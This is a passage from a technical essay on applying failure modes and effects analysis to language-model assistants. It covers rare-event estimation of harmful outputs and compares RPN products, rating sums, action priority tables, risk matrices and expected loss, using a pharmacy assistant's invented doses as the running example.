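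Their two most successful methods use importance sampling. These methods draw more of the inputs that are likely to cause the output, then weight each input by its original probability divided by its new one. If 20 of 100 sampled inputs cause the output, and each of those 20 was 1,000 times more likely to be drawn than under the original distribution, each counts as 0.001. The estimate is then 20 × 0.001 / 100, or 2 × 10⁻⁴.

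A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need to find any input that causes the output. It splits the model's internal state for each of n inputs into two parts and recombines them in all n² ways, as if the parts were independent. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. The tests of all the methods used inputs made of independently drawn tokens and looked at a single output token, whereas identifying an invented dose means looking at a whole answer to a meaningful question.

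In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried adaptive multilevel splitting on the same models. This method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if a tenth of cases pass each of five steps, the probability is 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁵. After each step, the method makes variations on the cases that passed, so that enough remain for the next.

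Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, and quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more between tokens. The spread of the errors ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 decades across the methods, or about one to five ratings on the two-thirds-decade scale. Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depended on how much harm a mistake would do, since overestimating is safer when missing a failure would be serious. They caution that their estimates are not certified limits and that nobody has tested the method on models as large as today's.

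Angell and colleagues worked with complete answers and larger models. They first asked five models 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next token, but it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 random attempts. They then altered each model's internal state so that it gave harmful answers more often, and weighted the results as in importance sampling. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. It also worked for hallucinations on 20 leading questions, though the gain was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

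Some of the estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², but the comparison leaves out questions for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained no harmful one. It therefore supports the method down to about 10⁻⁴ and provides little evidence for much lower probabilities. The estimates also depend on wording. The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² was for one question to the model Phi-4, and a paraphrase of that question had an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻³, so an estimate for a single wording cannot replace an average over the traffic.

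The most recent method, weighted ensemble sampling, leaves the model unchanged. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through many answers, sort the unfinished answers into groups, and continue more of those that seem likely to go wrong. When they copy an answer, they divide its weight among the copies, so the estimate is correct on average however they choose the groups.

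In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text in 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ of about a million stories. With 14,336 stories per run, the best version of the new method gave an average of 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs, but the standard deviation was 2.00 × 10⁻⁵, so a single run could easily be several ratings off. Liu and colleagues calculated that the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, but less efficient when the groups were poorly chosen. They also tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, but the harmful answers in the categories they highlight occurred in 0.25% to 3.8% of cases, which is often enough for ordinary sampling to measure.

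With weighted ensemble sampling, an FMEA team can still use the same answers if it changes its definition of the failure. At the widest definition of a toxic story that Liu and colleagues tried, estimates from two methods that steer the model towards toxic text were about 60% too low, while those from most versions of weighted ensemble sampling stayed within 3%.

None of these methods yet gives a team an occurrence rating for a commercial assistant. The more accurate ones need access to the model's internal workings, which customers of a commercial model seldom have, and the work on complete answers estimates the risk for only one prompt at a time. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues cover many prompts but have large errors. Better sampling does not correct grading mistakes either. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, a precise estimate of the flag rate will still be about 1%,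 even if real errors are much rarer.

### Ratings by judgment

Before launch, a team may have no useful counts. Carlson regards this as normal because engineers should do a design FMEA early, when test results are often unavailable. He advises teams to consider the record of similar products, how much the new product differs from them, and the controls that prevent the failure. He also advises against averaging members' ratings, preferring to ask for their reasons and reach agreement.

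Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, recommend the TG-100 method to clinics that buy machine-learning software, arguing that radiotherapy clinics already use it to manage machines with many parts that might fail. But they warn that good test results do not show that a model is robust. A model they trained to outline livers in scans did well on its test set, yet a barely visible change to a scan clearly worsened the outline. Clinics therefore need information about robustness from the vendor, and Mercolli and colleagues want vendors to document how they tested it.

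A team can combine expert judgment with test results. Suppose an expert enters "4 to 7" and considers the four ratings equally likely, with failure rates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each band. If the team then finds no failures in 10,000 answers, the probability of a 4 rises to about 81%, the probability of a 5 falls to 19%, and 6 and 7 are practically ruled out. The test alone would not rule out ratings below 4, so the conclusion still depends partly on the expert's judgment.

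A worksheet should therefore distinguish judged ratings from measured ones, which the usual single column for occurrence does not do. The main objection is that the label "measured" might earn a rating more trust than it deserves. In the grading example, an expert who guessed 5 would have been right, while the measured rating was 8. A short note on the evidence avoids this better than a letter code:

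| Occurrence | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 5 (4 to 6) | Measured: 3 failures in 10,000 answers from ordinary traffic, all read by pharmacists |
| At most 5 | Measured: no failures in 10,000 answers from ordinary traffic, all read by pharmacists |
| 4 to 7 | Judged: two engineers, from experience with an earlier assistant |

The team can also use the note to decide what to test next. For the engineers' rating range of "4 to 7", about 1,400 answers without a failure would be enough to rule out the 7.

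## Multiplying or adding the ratings

After a team has measured how often its assistant invents a dose, it still has to compare that row of the worksheet with the others. Most teams multiply the three ratings in each row to get the RPN. Critics say that ratings can't validly be multiplied, and one critic has proposed adding the ratings instead. The choice matters more for a language model than for a steering pump because the model's failure rates need a logarithmic occurrence scale, and the RPN multiplies logarithms as if they were amounts.

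### The argument against the product

Bowles made the case at a reliability conference in 2003 and in a journal article, *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), which calls the method easy to apply but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". The first of its objections is that the RPN treats rankings as quantities. The statistician Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, spells out the reasoning, which has three premises and a conclusion:

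1. The severity, occurrence and detection ratings are ordinal, so they give an order but not a distance.
2. Multiplication has meaning only on a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero.
3. The RPN is the product of three such ratings.
4. Therefore the RPN, and any ranking based on it, has no meaning.

Wheeler's name for the result is "nonsense squared".

The third premise is true by definition, and renumbering the scales is enough to support the second. The pharmacy's row for invented doses has S = 9, O = 5 and D = 4, which gives an RPN of 180. Suppose another row, for answers that cite the wrong page of the leaflet, has S = 2, O = 10 and D = 9. Its RPN is also 180. If the scales ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the products would be 96 for the invented dose and 72 for the wrong page. If they ran from 2 to 11, the products would be 300 and 330. The ranking of the two rows therefore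 depends on where the numbering starts.

This conclusion is too strong, however. If one failure mode has ratings at least as high as another's in all three respects, and higher in at least one, its RPN is higher under any numbering that uses positive numbers and keeps the order. For two failure modes with ratings drawn at random, this settles the order in about a third of cases. In the other two-thirds, where a team most wants help from a formula, each failure mode is worse than the other in at least one respect, and the order of their RPNs depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

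### How much an occurrence rating can carry

The first premise is weaker for occurrence than for severity, because occurrence tables usually give a frequency for each rating, while severity tables mostly use words. The occurrence table in IEC (2006), an earlier edition of the international FMEA standard, is titled "Failure mode occurrence related to frequency and probability of occurrence". The steps on the two-thirds-decade scale are also equal, so the rating is on an interval scale apart from rounding.

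This does not rescue the product. Without the rounding, the occurrence rating on a logarithmic scale is

O = 2 + log(p/p₀) / log b

so it is a logarithm of the probability plus a constant, and the constant depends on where the team chose to begin the scale. A rating of 10 is twice a rating of 5 as a numeral, but it stands for a failure about 2,150 times as frequent.

Adding the logarithms of two quantities gives the logarithm of their product. For example, the base-10 logarithms of 100 and 1,000 are 2 and 3, and their sum, 5, is the logarithm of the product, 100,000. Multiplying the logarithms instead gives 6, which is the logarithm of 1,000,000. The RPN is a product of ratings, so whenever the ratings are logarithmic, it multiplies logarithms that should be added.

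Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, asks what the product of two ratings would mean if their labels were letters, and why the values should "be multiplied and not be added". He criticizes a draft of IEC 62443-3-2, a security standard for industrial control systems. The draft rated the likelihood and impact of an attack from 1 to 5, multiplied the ratings, divided the product by a tolerable risk of 4 and converted the result into a required security level. A likely attack (4) with a minor impact (2) scored 8 and required level 1, while a possible attack (3) with a moderate impact (3) scored 9 and required level 2. If the scales were logarithmic with equal steps, the two risks would be about the same, since both pairs add up to 6.

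The draft failed its vote. According to Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, this was mainly because the draft fit poorly with the rest of the standard and had theoretical deficiencies. The article also reproduces a matrix, based on ISO 27005 (a general standard for information security risk), in which each cell is the sum of its row and column ratings.

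### Gaps, ties and uneven steps

Other objections concern the arithmetic of the RPN. Three ratings from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways, but Wheeler points out that their products take only 120 different values. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, note that 88% of the range from 1 to 1,000 is empty. The six highest values are 1,000, 900, 810, 800, 729 and 720. The values 60, 72 and 120 each come from 24 different combinations.

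The gaps also make an RPN easy to misjudge. Wheeler counts 862 combinations with RPNs below 360, although 360 looks modest on a scale that runs to 1,000. Fifteen combinations give exactly 360, so ranking by RPN makes them equally urgent. One of them describes a safety hazard that strikes without warning in about one vehicle in three and has a moderately high chance of being discovered during design. Another describes an equally common fault of fit and finish that nobody can detect during design.

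The effect of raising one rating by a point also depends on the other two ratings. One more point of severity adds 64 to the RPN if occurrence and detection are both 8, as Ciani and colleagues note, but only 1 if both are 1.

Using fewer rating levels does not fix these problems. One of Wheeler's clients used only the ratings 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the 64 possible combinations gave 16 different products.

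The most serious of these faults is that the RPN can give very different risks the same value or rank them in the wrong order. Gaps don't affect a ranking, which uses only the order of the values. Ties are harmless, and even desirable, if the tied failure modes carry similar risks.

A reader's comment on Wheeler's column partly defends the RPN. In the reader's experience, teams avoid very high and very low ratings, so most real RPNs fall between the 5th and 35th percentiles of the range. Ratings near the middle produce fewer extreme mismatches. This defense is weaker for language models, because a team that calculates its occurrence ratings from counts will use the whole scale. The five example failure modes, A to E, have probabilities from 0.30 down to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and occurrence ratings of 10, 9, 8, 5 and 2.

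### What the product does to a language model's rows

If a team reduces each of those five probabilities by a factor of 4.64, every occurrence rating on the two-thirds-decade scale falls by one. The last column assumes 600,000 queries a day.

| Failure mode | Occurrence rating | Fall in RPN | Failures prevented per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 9 | 10% | 141,000 |
| B | 9 to 8 | 11% | 56,500 |
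| C | 8 to 7 | 12.5% | 7,060 |
| D | 5 to 4 | 20% | 141 |
| E | 2 to 1 | 50% | 0.9 |

The model improves by the same factor in every row, but the percentage reduction in RPN is five times as large for the rarest failure as for the most common. A manager who judged the work by percentage reductions in RPN would put the effort into E, where it prevents about one failure a day.

Lowering the occurrence rating by one step reduces the risk priority number by S × D points, which is 90 if severity is 9 and detection is 10, but only 4 if both are 2. In both cases, the step corresponds to dividing the error probability by 4.64, which also divides the risk by 4.64.

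Failure modes with the same RPN can also differ greatly in risk. Suppose severity has a logarithmic scale with the same band ratio as occurrence, so that each step means 4.64 times as much harm. If detection ratings are equal, a failure mode with O = 10 and S = 2 has the same RPN as one with O = 4 and S = 5, because both pairs multiply to 20. The first is six steps higher in occurrence, which makes it 4.64⁶, or 10,000, times as frequent. The second is three steps higher in severity, which makes it 4.64³, or 100, times as harmful. The first therefore carries about 100 times the risk of the second.

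When all three ratings vary, the RPN can rank the less risky of two failure modes higher. Ratings of 10, 10 and 2 multiply to 200, while three ratings of 6 multiply to 216. If all three scales have a band ratio of 4.64, the failure mode with the lower RPN carries about 464 times the risk of the other.

### Adding the ratings

Braband's alternative is the sum O + S + D, which *Definition and Analysis of a New Risk Priority Number Concept* (Braband, 2004) calls the Improved Risk Priority Number. The paper describes it as resting on a sound model of risk while being as easy to use as the RPN. In 2018, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) added it to the FMEA standard, IEC 60812, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)*. An informative annex lists it as the "Alternative risk priority number method" next to the ordinary RPN, so users may choose either. Ciani and colleagues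 explain that the alternative is meant for cases where analysts can quantify the ratings on a logarithmic scale.

The reason for adding follows from the definition of risk as an expected loss. Let p be the per-query probability of a failure, m the share of failures that the checks miss, and c the loss from one missed failure. The expected loss per query is

R = p × m × c

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

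log R = log p + log m + log c

Now suppose that the team rates p, m and c on three logarithmic scales with the same band ratio b, and with lower limits p₀, m₀ and c₀. Each rating is 2 plus a logarithm to the base b, rounded down. Rounding down removes some amount between 0 and 1 from each, never quite reaching 1. If r is the total amount removed, then

O + S + D = 6 + log(R/R₀) / log b − r

where R₀ = p₀ × m₀ × c₀ and r is at least 0 and less than 3. The sum therefore follows the logarithm of the risk, up to rounding. Multiplying the risk by b raises the sum by one on average, and it makes no difference whether the increase comes from more failures, worse failures or weaker checks. A team that starts its scale at a different p₀ moves every sum by about the same amount, so the choice of starting point no longer decides the ranking, as it could with the product.

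To compare the two formulas, suppose the pharmacy rates losses on nine bands from one cent to $10,000 and the share of failures missed on the two-thirds-decade scale. The table lists invented losses and missed shares for failure modes A to E, with the ratings in brackets.

| Failure mode | Probability (O) | Loss if missed (S) | Share missed (D) | RPN | Sum | Expected loss per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
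| A | 0.30 (10) | $0.03 (2) | 50% (10) | 200 | 22 | $4.50 |
| B | 0.12 (9) | $0.20 (3) | 2% (8) | 216 | 20 | $0.48 |
| C | 0.015 (8) | $2 (5) | 30% (10) | 400 | 23 | $9.00 |
| D | 3 × 10⁻⁴ (5) | $50 (7) | 5% (9) | 315 | 21 | $0.75 |
| E | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (2) | $5,000 (10) | 50% (10) | 200 | 22 | $5.00 |

Both formulas put C first. The RPN then ranks failure modes D and B above A and E, although the expected losses from A and E are roughly six to ten times as large. The sum orders all five correctly except that it ties A and E, whose expected losses differ by only 11%. Other invented figures would produce a smaller disagreement, but the cause is general. Multiplying can rank a failure mode with three middling ratings above one with a single low rating, even if the other two are at the top of the scale.

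The comparison by Ciani and colleagues also includes the logarithm of the RPN, which is easy to confuse with Braband's sum. Taking the logarithm of the product of the ratings compresses the values into a range from 0 to 3 but leaves the ranking of failure modes unchanged. Braband's formula instead adds ratings that are already logarithms.

### How far a sum can mislead

Rounding limits what the sum can show. Rearranging the formula gives the range of risks that share a sum T:

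R₀ × bᵀ⁻⁶ ≤ R < R₀ × bᵀ⁻³

The upper end is b³ times the lower end, a factor of 100 when b = 4.64. In the pharmacy's example, a sum of 20 means an expected loss between about 2 cents and $2.15 per 1,000 answers. Two failure modes with the same sum can therefore differ in risk by a factor of almost 100 if one lies near the top of all three bands and the other near the bottom.

A higher sum can belong to the smaller risk. If one sum exceeds another by k, the ratio of the first risk to the second is greater than bᵏ⁻³ and less than bᵏ⁺³. The failure mode with the higher sum could therefore have as little as about 1/21.5 of the other's risk if the sums differ by 1, or about 1/4.64 if they differ by 2. Only a difference of 3 or more guarantees that the higher sum belongs to the larger risk. These limits apply to ratings from 2 to 10. The range covered by a rating of 1 has no lower limit, so a row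 that contains one could carry almost no risk.

The worst cases are rare. If the values are spread evenly and independently within their bands on a logarithmic scale, two failure modes with equal sums typically differ in risk by a factor of about 3. The failure mode with the higher sum has the lower risk in about 8% of cases when the sums differ by 1, and in about 1 case in 720 when they differ by 2. A team can reasonably treat a difference of 2 as real and a difference of 1 as a strong hint.

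Braband requires of any such number that similar risks get the same value and that the same value represent similar risks. Neither formula meets both requirements fully. He shows that with typical scales, risks with the same product can differ by a factor of almost 1,000. On the two-thirds-decade scales, ratings of 10, 10 and 2 have the same RPN as ratings of 8, 5 and 5, but the risks at the middles of their bands differ by a factor of 464, before any rounding. With sums, rounding is the only source of error, provided that the scales have the same band ratio.

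Wider bands increase the rounding error. Ciani and colleagues recommend five levels or fewer for each rating, partly because the failure rates of a typical system's components vary by only a few orders of magnitude, but a language model's failure rates vary by five or more. Five levels across six decades give a band ratio of 31.6, so two failure modes with equal sums could differ in risk by a factor of nearly 32,000.

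### When the scales do not match

The proof requires all three scales to be logarithmic with the same band ratio, which few worksheets satisfy. Severity is the hardest scale to make fit. The TG-100 radiotherapy severity scale that Emert and colleagues used runs from "No effects" to "Catastrophic" without figures, so nobody can say how many times worse a 9 is than an 8.

The answer can change the ranking. The pharmacy's invented dose (S = 9, O = 5, D = 4) has a sum of 18, and the wrong page number (S = 2, O = 10, D = 9) has a sum of 21. If each step of severity means 4.64 times as much harm, the wrong page number carries about 100 times the risk of the invented dose. Under that assumption, the seven steps between their severity ratings make an overdose about 46,000 times as bad as a wrong page number. The result is hard to believe, probably because the true factor is much larger. If each step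 of severity meant ten times as much harm, the invented dose would carry about twice the risk of the wrong page number.

A team that knows its band ratios can correct for this with weights. If each step is tenfold for severity and 4.64-fold for the other two ratings, each point of severity counts 1.5 times as much, because a factor of ten equals 1.5 of the smaller steps. The weighted sums are 22.5 for the invented dose and 22 for the wrong page number. The correction is simple, but the team must decide how much worse each level of harm is than the one below. One reader of Wheeler's column suggests using the dollar cost of a failure for severity, with a very high penalty where life is at stake, but admits that exact figures are far easier in theory than in practice.

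In the TG-100 table, the detection rating stands for the probability that a failure goes undetected, from 0.01% for a 1 to more than 20% for a 10. But the steps are uneven. Going from 1 to 2 multiplies that probability by 20, while going from 8 to 9 multiplies it by only 1.33, from 15% to 20%.

Moving detection to the two-thirds-decade scale would make the steps equal, but it would also change what the familiar ratings mean. A detection rating of 4, as in the pharmacy's row, would mean that the comparison with the leaflet misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 invented doses, which few teams could show. A check that misses between 1% and 100% of failures would rate 8, 9 or 10, so most of a team's checks would be at the top of the scale. These ratings would accurately show how little most checks contribute compared with a thousandfold difference in occurrence, though engineers used to detection ratings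 of 2 and 3 might find them odd.

Occurrence ratings from a published table cause a milder version of the same problem. On the per-thousand table, a step covers between 0.3 and 1.3 decades, so adding those ratings is only roughly right even if the other two scales are perfect.

### Ties and thresholds

The most obvious drawback of adding the ratings is that the sum has fewer possible values than the product. Sums of three ratings run from 3 to 30, so the 1,000 combinations share 28 values, with up to 75 combinations on one value. Two failure modes with randomly drawn ratings have equal sums in 5.5% of cases and equal RPNs in 1.2%. At these rates, a worksheet with 44 rows, as in the proton-therapy analysis, would contain about 52 tied pairs with the sum and 12 with the product.

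Ciani and colleagues compared the formulas on a train's heating and air-conditioning system. Three reliability experts rated ten failure modes, basing the occurrence ratings on the manufacturer's failure rates. The same failure ranked first under every formula, an electrical fault in the blower that drives air over the evaporator. The sum gave three other failure modes the same value, 21, although their ratings differed. Ciani and colleagues concluded that so many identical values made the sum's ranking meaningless, and that its narrow range made it hard to set a threshold for action. They judged the ordinary RPN's order the most reasonable.

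The comparison is less decisive than it sounds because it had no independent measure of risk, such as the cost of each failure, to check the rankings against. A formula that separates three failure modes is an improvement only if it puts them in the right order, and the three may carry about the same risk. The objection about thresholds holds for ratings based on words, as many severity ratings are. But if the three scales are logarithmic and matched, a threshold of 20 corresponds to a known range of expected losses, which no RPN threshold does.

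Two of the other formulas in the comparison use powers to break ties. One adds 3ᴼ, 3ˢ and 3ᴰ, which yields 220 different values. On logarithmic scales, this amounts to adding a probability to a loss, so the highest rating outweighs the other two. In the train example, this formula moved one failure mode from fourth place to second because of its high occurrence and severity. The other formula multiplies O × D by a constant raised to the power S, so it treats severity as a logarithm and the other two ratings as amounts. If all three are logarithms with the same base, the consistent formula is bᴼ × bˢ × bᴰ, which equals bᴼ⁺ˢ⁺ᴰ and therefore ranks failure modes exactly as the sum does.

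Ciani and colleagues find that no variant removes every fault of the RPN, and that each improvement makes another fault worse. This is correct for their list of faults, in which gaps and ties count as much as misleading values. For a team that wants its ranking to follow risk, a few more ties among similar risks are a minor drawback of adding the ratings, but only if the scales justify adding them.

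### A recent analysis that keeps the product

In their 2026 report on proton therapy, Emert and colleagues multiplied the ratings for consistency and convenience. They describe their occurrence and detection scales as "highly non-linear" and mention that they could have used an exponential formula. In an appendix, they accept that multiplying ordinal ratings lacks formal validity and that a higher RPN does not always mean a higher risk. They therefore treat the RPN as a stand-in for risk, use it only to compare methods of checking within one workflow, and draw conclusions from broad patterns instead of the ranks of single failure modes.

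This restriction addresses some of the criticism. Every method starts from the same 44 failure modes and baseline ratings, so the scale's arbitrary features affect all the methods in similar ways. But the main result is still a percentage reduction in summed RPNs: 40.3% for checks based on the treatment machine's log files, 34.7% for checks based on measurements, and 8.5% for an independent dose calculation.

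Equal percentage reductions in RPN can hide different reductions in risk. Suppose two failure modes have equal severity and occurrence, and each has a detection rating of 10 because 21% of its failures go unnoticed. Checking method A lowers the first mode's detection rating to 2 and leaves the second's at 10, while method B lowers both to 6. Both methods cut the total RPN by 40%, but by the percentages in the TG-100 table, A reduces unnoticed failures by about 50% and B by about 76%.

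Log files and measurements are only 5.6 percentage points apart, so another formula might reverse their order, but the independent calculation would probably stay last. Emert and colleagues warn against treating the ranking as a contest with one winner and recommend combining the methods. Their choice of formula is defensible, since a severity scale made of words gives no more reason to add than to multiply.

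The developer of an assistant has less reason to follow them. It can measure how often many failure modes occur and test how many known errors its checks miss, so severity is the only rating that rests mainly on judgment. If it can also quantify severity, it has p, m and c, and can multiply them without first rounding them to ratings.

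## Ranking failure modes without a product or a sum

A team can also rank its failure modes without multiplying or adding ratings. It can look up a priority in a table, sort by severity, place each failure mode on a risk matrix, or calculate an expected loss from the probability itself. The comparison below applies all four methods to failure modes A to E. It uses the invented losses (3 cents for A to $5,000 for E) and missed shares from the earlier comparison of the RPN with the sum, so the severity, occurrence and detection scales all have a band ratio of 4.64.

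### The action priority table

The 2019 handbook from AIAG and the VDA replaces the RPN with an action priority, as VDA QMC's *White Paper FMEA* (2023) confirms. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, also introduced the method. The team looks up its three ratings in a table, which gives a priority of high, medium or low. Relyence's software help page, *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, reproduces the table. If the priority is high, the team must improve its controls or document why the present ones are acceptable. The team should do this if the priority is medium, and may do it if the priority is low.

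The table groups occurrence ratings into 8 to 10, 6 to 7, 4 to 5, 2 to 3, and 1, and detection ratings into 7 to 10, 5 to 6, 2 to 4, and 1. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, 318 are high, 214 medium and 468 low.

Severity has the most influence on action priority. HBK, which sells FMEA software, compares two failure causes, one rated 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection, and the other rated 7, 4 and 4. The first has the lower RPN, 80 against 112, but its action priority is high and the second's is medium. The two methods can differ much more. Ratings of 9, 6 and 1 give an RPN of 54 and a high priority, while 6, 7 and 10 give 420 and a medium priority.

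The five failure modes come out as follows. The last column looks up occurrence in the per-thousand table instead of the two-thirds-decade scale.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Action priority | With per-thousand occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 10 | Medium | Medium |
| B | 3 | 9 | 8 | Medium | Medium |
| C | 5 | 8 | 10 | High | High |
| D | 7 | 5 | 9 | High | Medium |
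| E | 10 | 2 | 10 | High | Low |

The top occurrence group is too broad for language models. It covers every probability from 1% to 100% on the two-thirds-decade scale, and everything above 1% on the per-thousand table. A team could reduce A's failure rate from 30% to 1% without changing its priority. If most of a model's failure modes have occurrence ratings of 8 to 10, the table sorts them by severity and detection alone. Any failure with a severity of 7 or more then gets high priority, however good the check is, and any with a severity of 2 or 3 gets medium priority at most.

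This grouping is defensible because the table is for deciding whether to act, and a serious failure in more than 1% of answers plainly calls for action. But it doesn't help a team with 20 rows rated high choose where to start.

At the other end, an occurrence rating of 1 always gives a low priority, even with a severity of 10. This makes sense in the handbook, where a 1 means the cause cannot occur. On the per-thousand table, however, E also gets a 1, although at 600,000 queries a day it would happen about 1.2 times a day and cost $3,000 a day. A team that combines the action priority table with a numerical scale should reserve the rating of 1 for failures it has eliminated.

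The priority can also skip a level. The pharmacy's invented dose has a severity of 9, an occurrence of 5 and a detection of 4, which give it a high priority. If a better instruction lowered the occurrence rating to 4, the priority would stay high. At 3, it would drop straight from high to low.

### Sorting by severity first

Wheeler would write the three ratings side by side as a code, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection, and sort the codes from highest to lowest. He uses ratings from 1 to 5, so each of the 125 possible combinations has its own code. The ranking depends only on the order of the ratings, so renumbering a scale without changing its order cannot affect it. This avoids the main objection to the RPN.

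A comment on his column suggests using the digits 0 to 9 for ten-level scales. Subtracting 1 from each rating gives the codes 919 for E, 648 for D, 479 for C, 287 for B and 199 for A. Because the five severities all differ, severity alone determines the order. A would stay last even if it affected every answer, and D ranks above C although C's expected loss is 12 times as large.

Another reader of the column asks whether 799 or 811 is the higher risk. The code always puts 811 first. It also ranks a failure with severity 8 and occurrence 2 above one with severity 7 and occurrence 9, even though the second is about 46,000 times as frequent on the two-thirds-decade scale. That order is right only if one step up in severity means more than 46,000 times as much harm.

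Wheeler recommends the code for the design phase. For a process already running, he sees no need for an FMEA, because charts of its results show where the problems are. An assistant with measured failure rates is closer to a running process than to a design, so his advice would favor the measurements.

A reader who works in product development uses a milder version, with three severity classes (9 and 10, 4 to 8, and 1 to 3), and ranks by RPN within each class. Ranking by expected loss within the classes instead would give E, C, D, A, B. With these classes, failures that could injure someone stay at the top and the rest are ranked mostly by frequency, although a very frequent failure with severity 8 would still rank below a very rare one with severity 9.

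### Cox's conditions for a risk matrix

Each cell of a risk matrix pairs a frequency band with a severity band and has a color or priority. The bands can be words or numbers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives a numerical example, a likelihood between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per year at one site.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined how well such grids agree with risk calculated as frequency times severity. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions for a matrix with red, yellow and green cells:

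- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: if frequency and severity rise together, a risk cannot go from green to red without passing through another color.
- Consistent coloring: equal risks get the same color. No grid can satisfy this everywhere, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

Weak consistency rules out many matrices. Combinations with the same risk lie on a falling curve, since keeping risk constant at a higher severity requires a lower frequency. Suppose a red cell and a green cell share an edge. The curve through the middle of that edge enters both cells, so part of the green cell lies above it and part of the red cell lies below it. Some risks in the green cell are therefore larger than some in the red cell, which violates weak consistency. The action priority table has this problem where its rating changes directly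 from high to low.

A red cell can't lie in the bottom row or the left column either, because those cells contain risks close to zero. Together, the three conditions require the bottom row and left column to be green, and allow no red in the second row or column. A three-color 3×3 matrix can then have only one red cell, in the top right corner, and a 4×4 matrix has four red cells in that corner. The remaining cells are yellow.

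Published matrices often fail these tests. A review of oil-industry papers in JPT found that most had colored their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones. Krisper repeats an example from Cox in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, much like a chatbot's small, constant errors, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably get the top frequency rating, so severity determines their ranking. The small leak gets the lower priority even though it loses 52.5 pounds a week.

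### Why a matrix can do worse than chance

Cox's most serious result concerns risks whose severity falls as their frequency rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu explain it in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015), using a 2×2 matrix in which frequency and severity always add up to the same number.

Suppose each failure's frequency and severity add up to 0.75, and each axis runs from 0 to 1, with the line between low and high at 0.5. A failure with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is high on one axis, so the matrix rates it medium, but its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.065. A failure with a frequency of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both axes, so the matrix rates it low, but its risk is 0.14. Every medium failure in this example has a risk below 0.125, and every low one has a risk of at least 0.125. The matrix therefore puts every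 medium-low pair in the wrong order, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

Language-model failures seem to fit the pattern, though the evidence is patchy. *LLM Harms* (2025) contrasts rare fatal advice from a medical assistant with students' widespread use of ChatGPT for homework, but measures neither frequency. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an assistant, found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. Software development made up about 40% of use and posed minimal risk of this kind, while about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of disempowering the user. These figures relate risk to topic, so they support the pattern only indirectly. Wang's counts support it more directly, since fabrications were over a thousand times rarer than errors in general. In clinical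 notes, however, nearly half the hallucinations were major.

There are also reasons to expect the pattern. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk management makes the most severe hazards rarer, and model developers presumably work hardest on the errors they fear most. Giving each severity level its own row also tends to produce the pattern in the worksheet.

A negative correlation between frequency and severity does not by itself make a risk matrix useless. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on 12 infection risks from blood donations in Canada, with frequencies from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.9. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, yet the risks rated medium were larger than those rated low, although the low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. The logarithmic axes probably helped. Ranking errors appeared only in artificial cases generated from a curve fitted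 to the data. The test was small and the severities were judgments, but the results suggest that Cox's example is an extreme case.

The choice of axes changes how failure modes A to E are rated. On a 3×3 matrix with equal linear bands, all five have a probability below one third, so they fall in the bottom row and are green under Cox's coloring. On logarithmic axes with the same band ratio, lines of equal risk run diagonally, and the team can color the cells by the sum of the occurrence and severity ratings. If a sum up to 11 is low, 12 or 13 is medium, and 14 or more is high, then all five are medium, because C has a sum of 13 and the other four have 12.

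This answer is correct only for risk before any checks. At that stage, the five failure modes carry similar risks, costing between $9 and $30 per 1,000 answers. Most of the difference between them comes from the checks, which a matrix of frequency and severity leaves out.

### Expected loss

The remaining alternative is to rank failure modes directly by expected loss (probability × share missed × loss if missed), which the sum of ratings only approximates.

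| Failure mode | Action priority | Rank by code | Matrix | Expected loss per 1,000 answers | Rank by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Medium | 5 | Medium | $4.50 | 3 |
| B | Medium | 4 | Medium | $0.48 | 5 |
| C | High | 3 | Medium | $9.00 | 1 |
| D | High | 2 | Medium | $0.75 | 4 |
| E | High | 1 | Medium | $5.00 | 2 |

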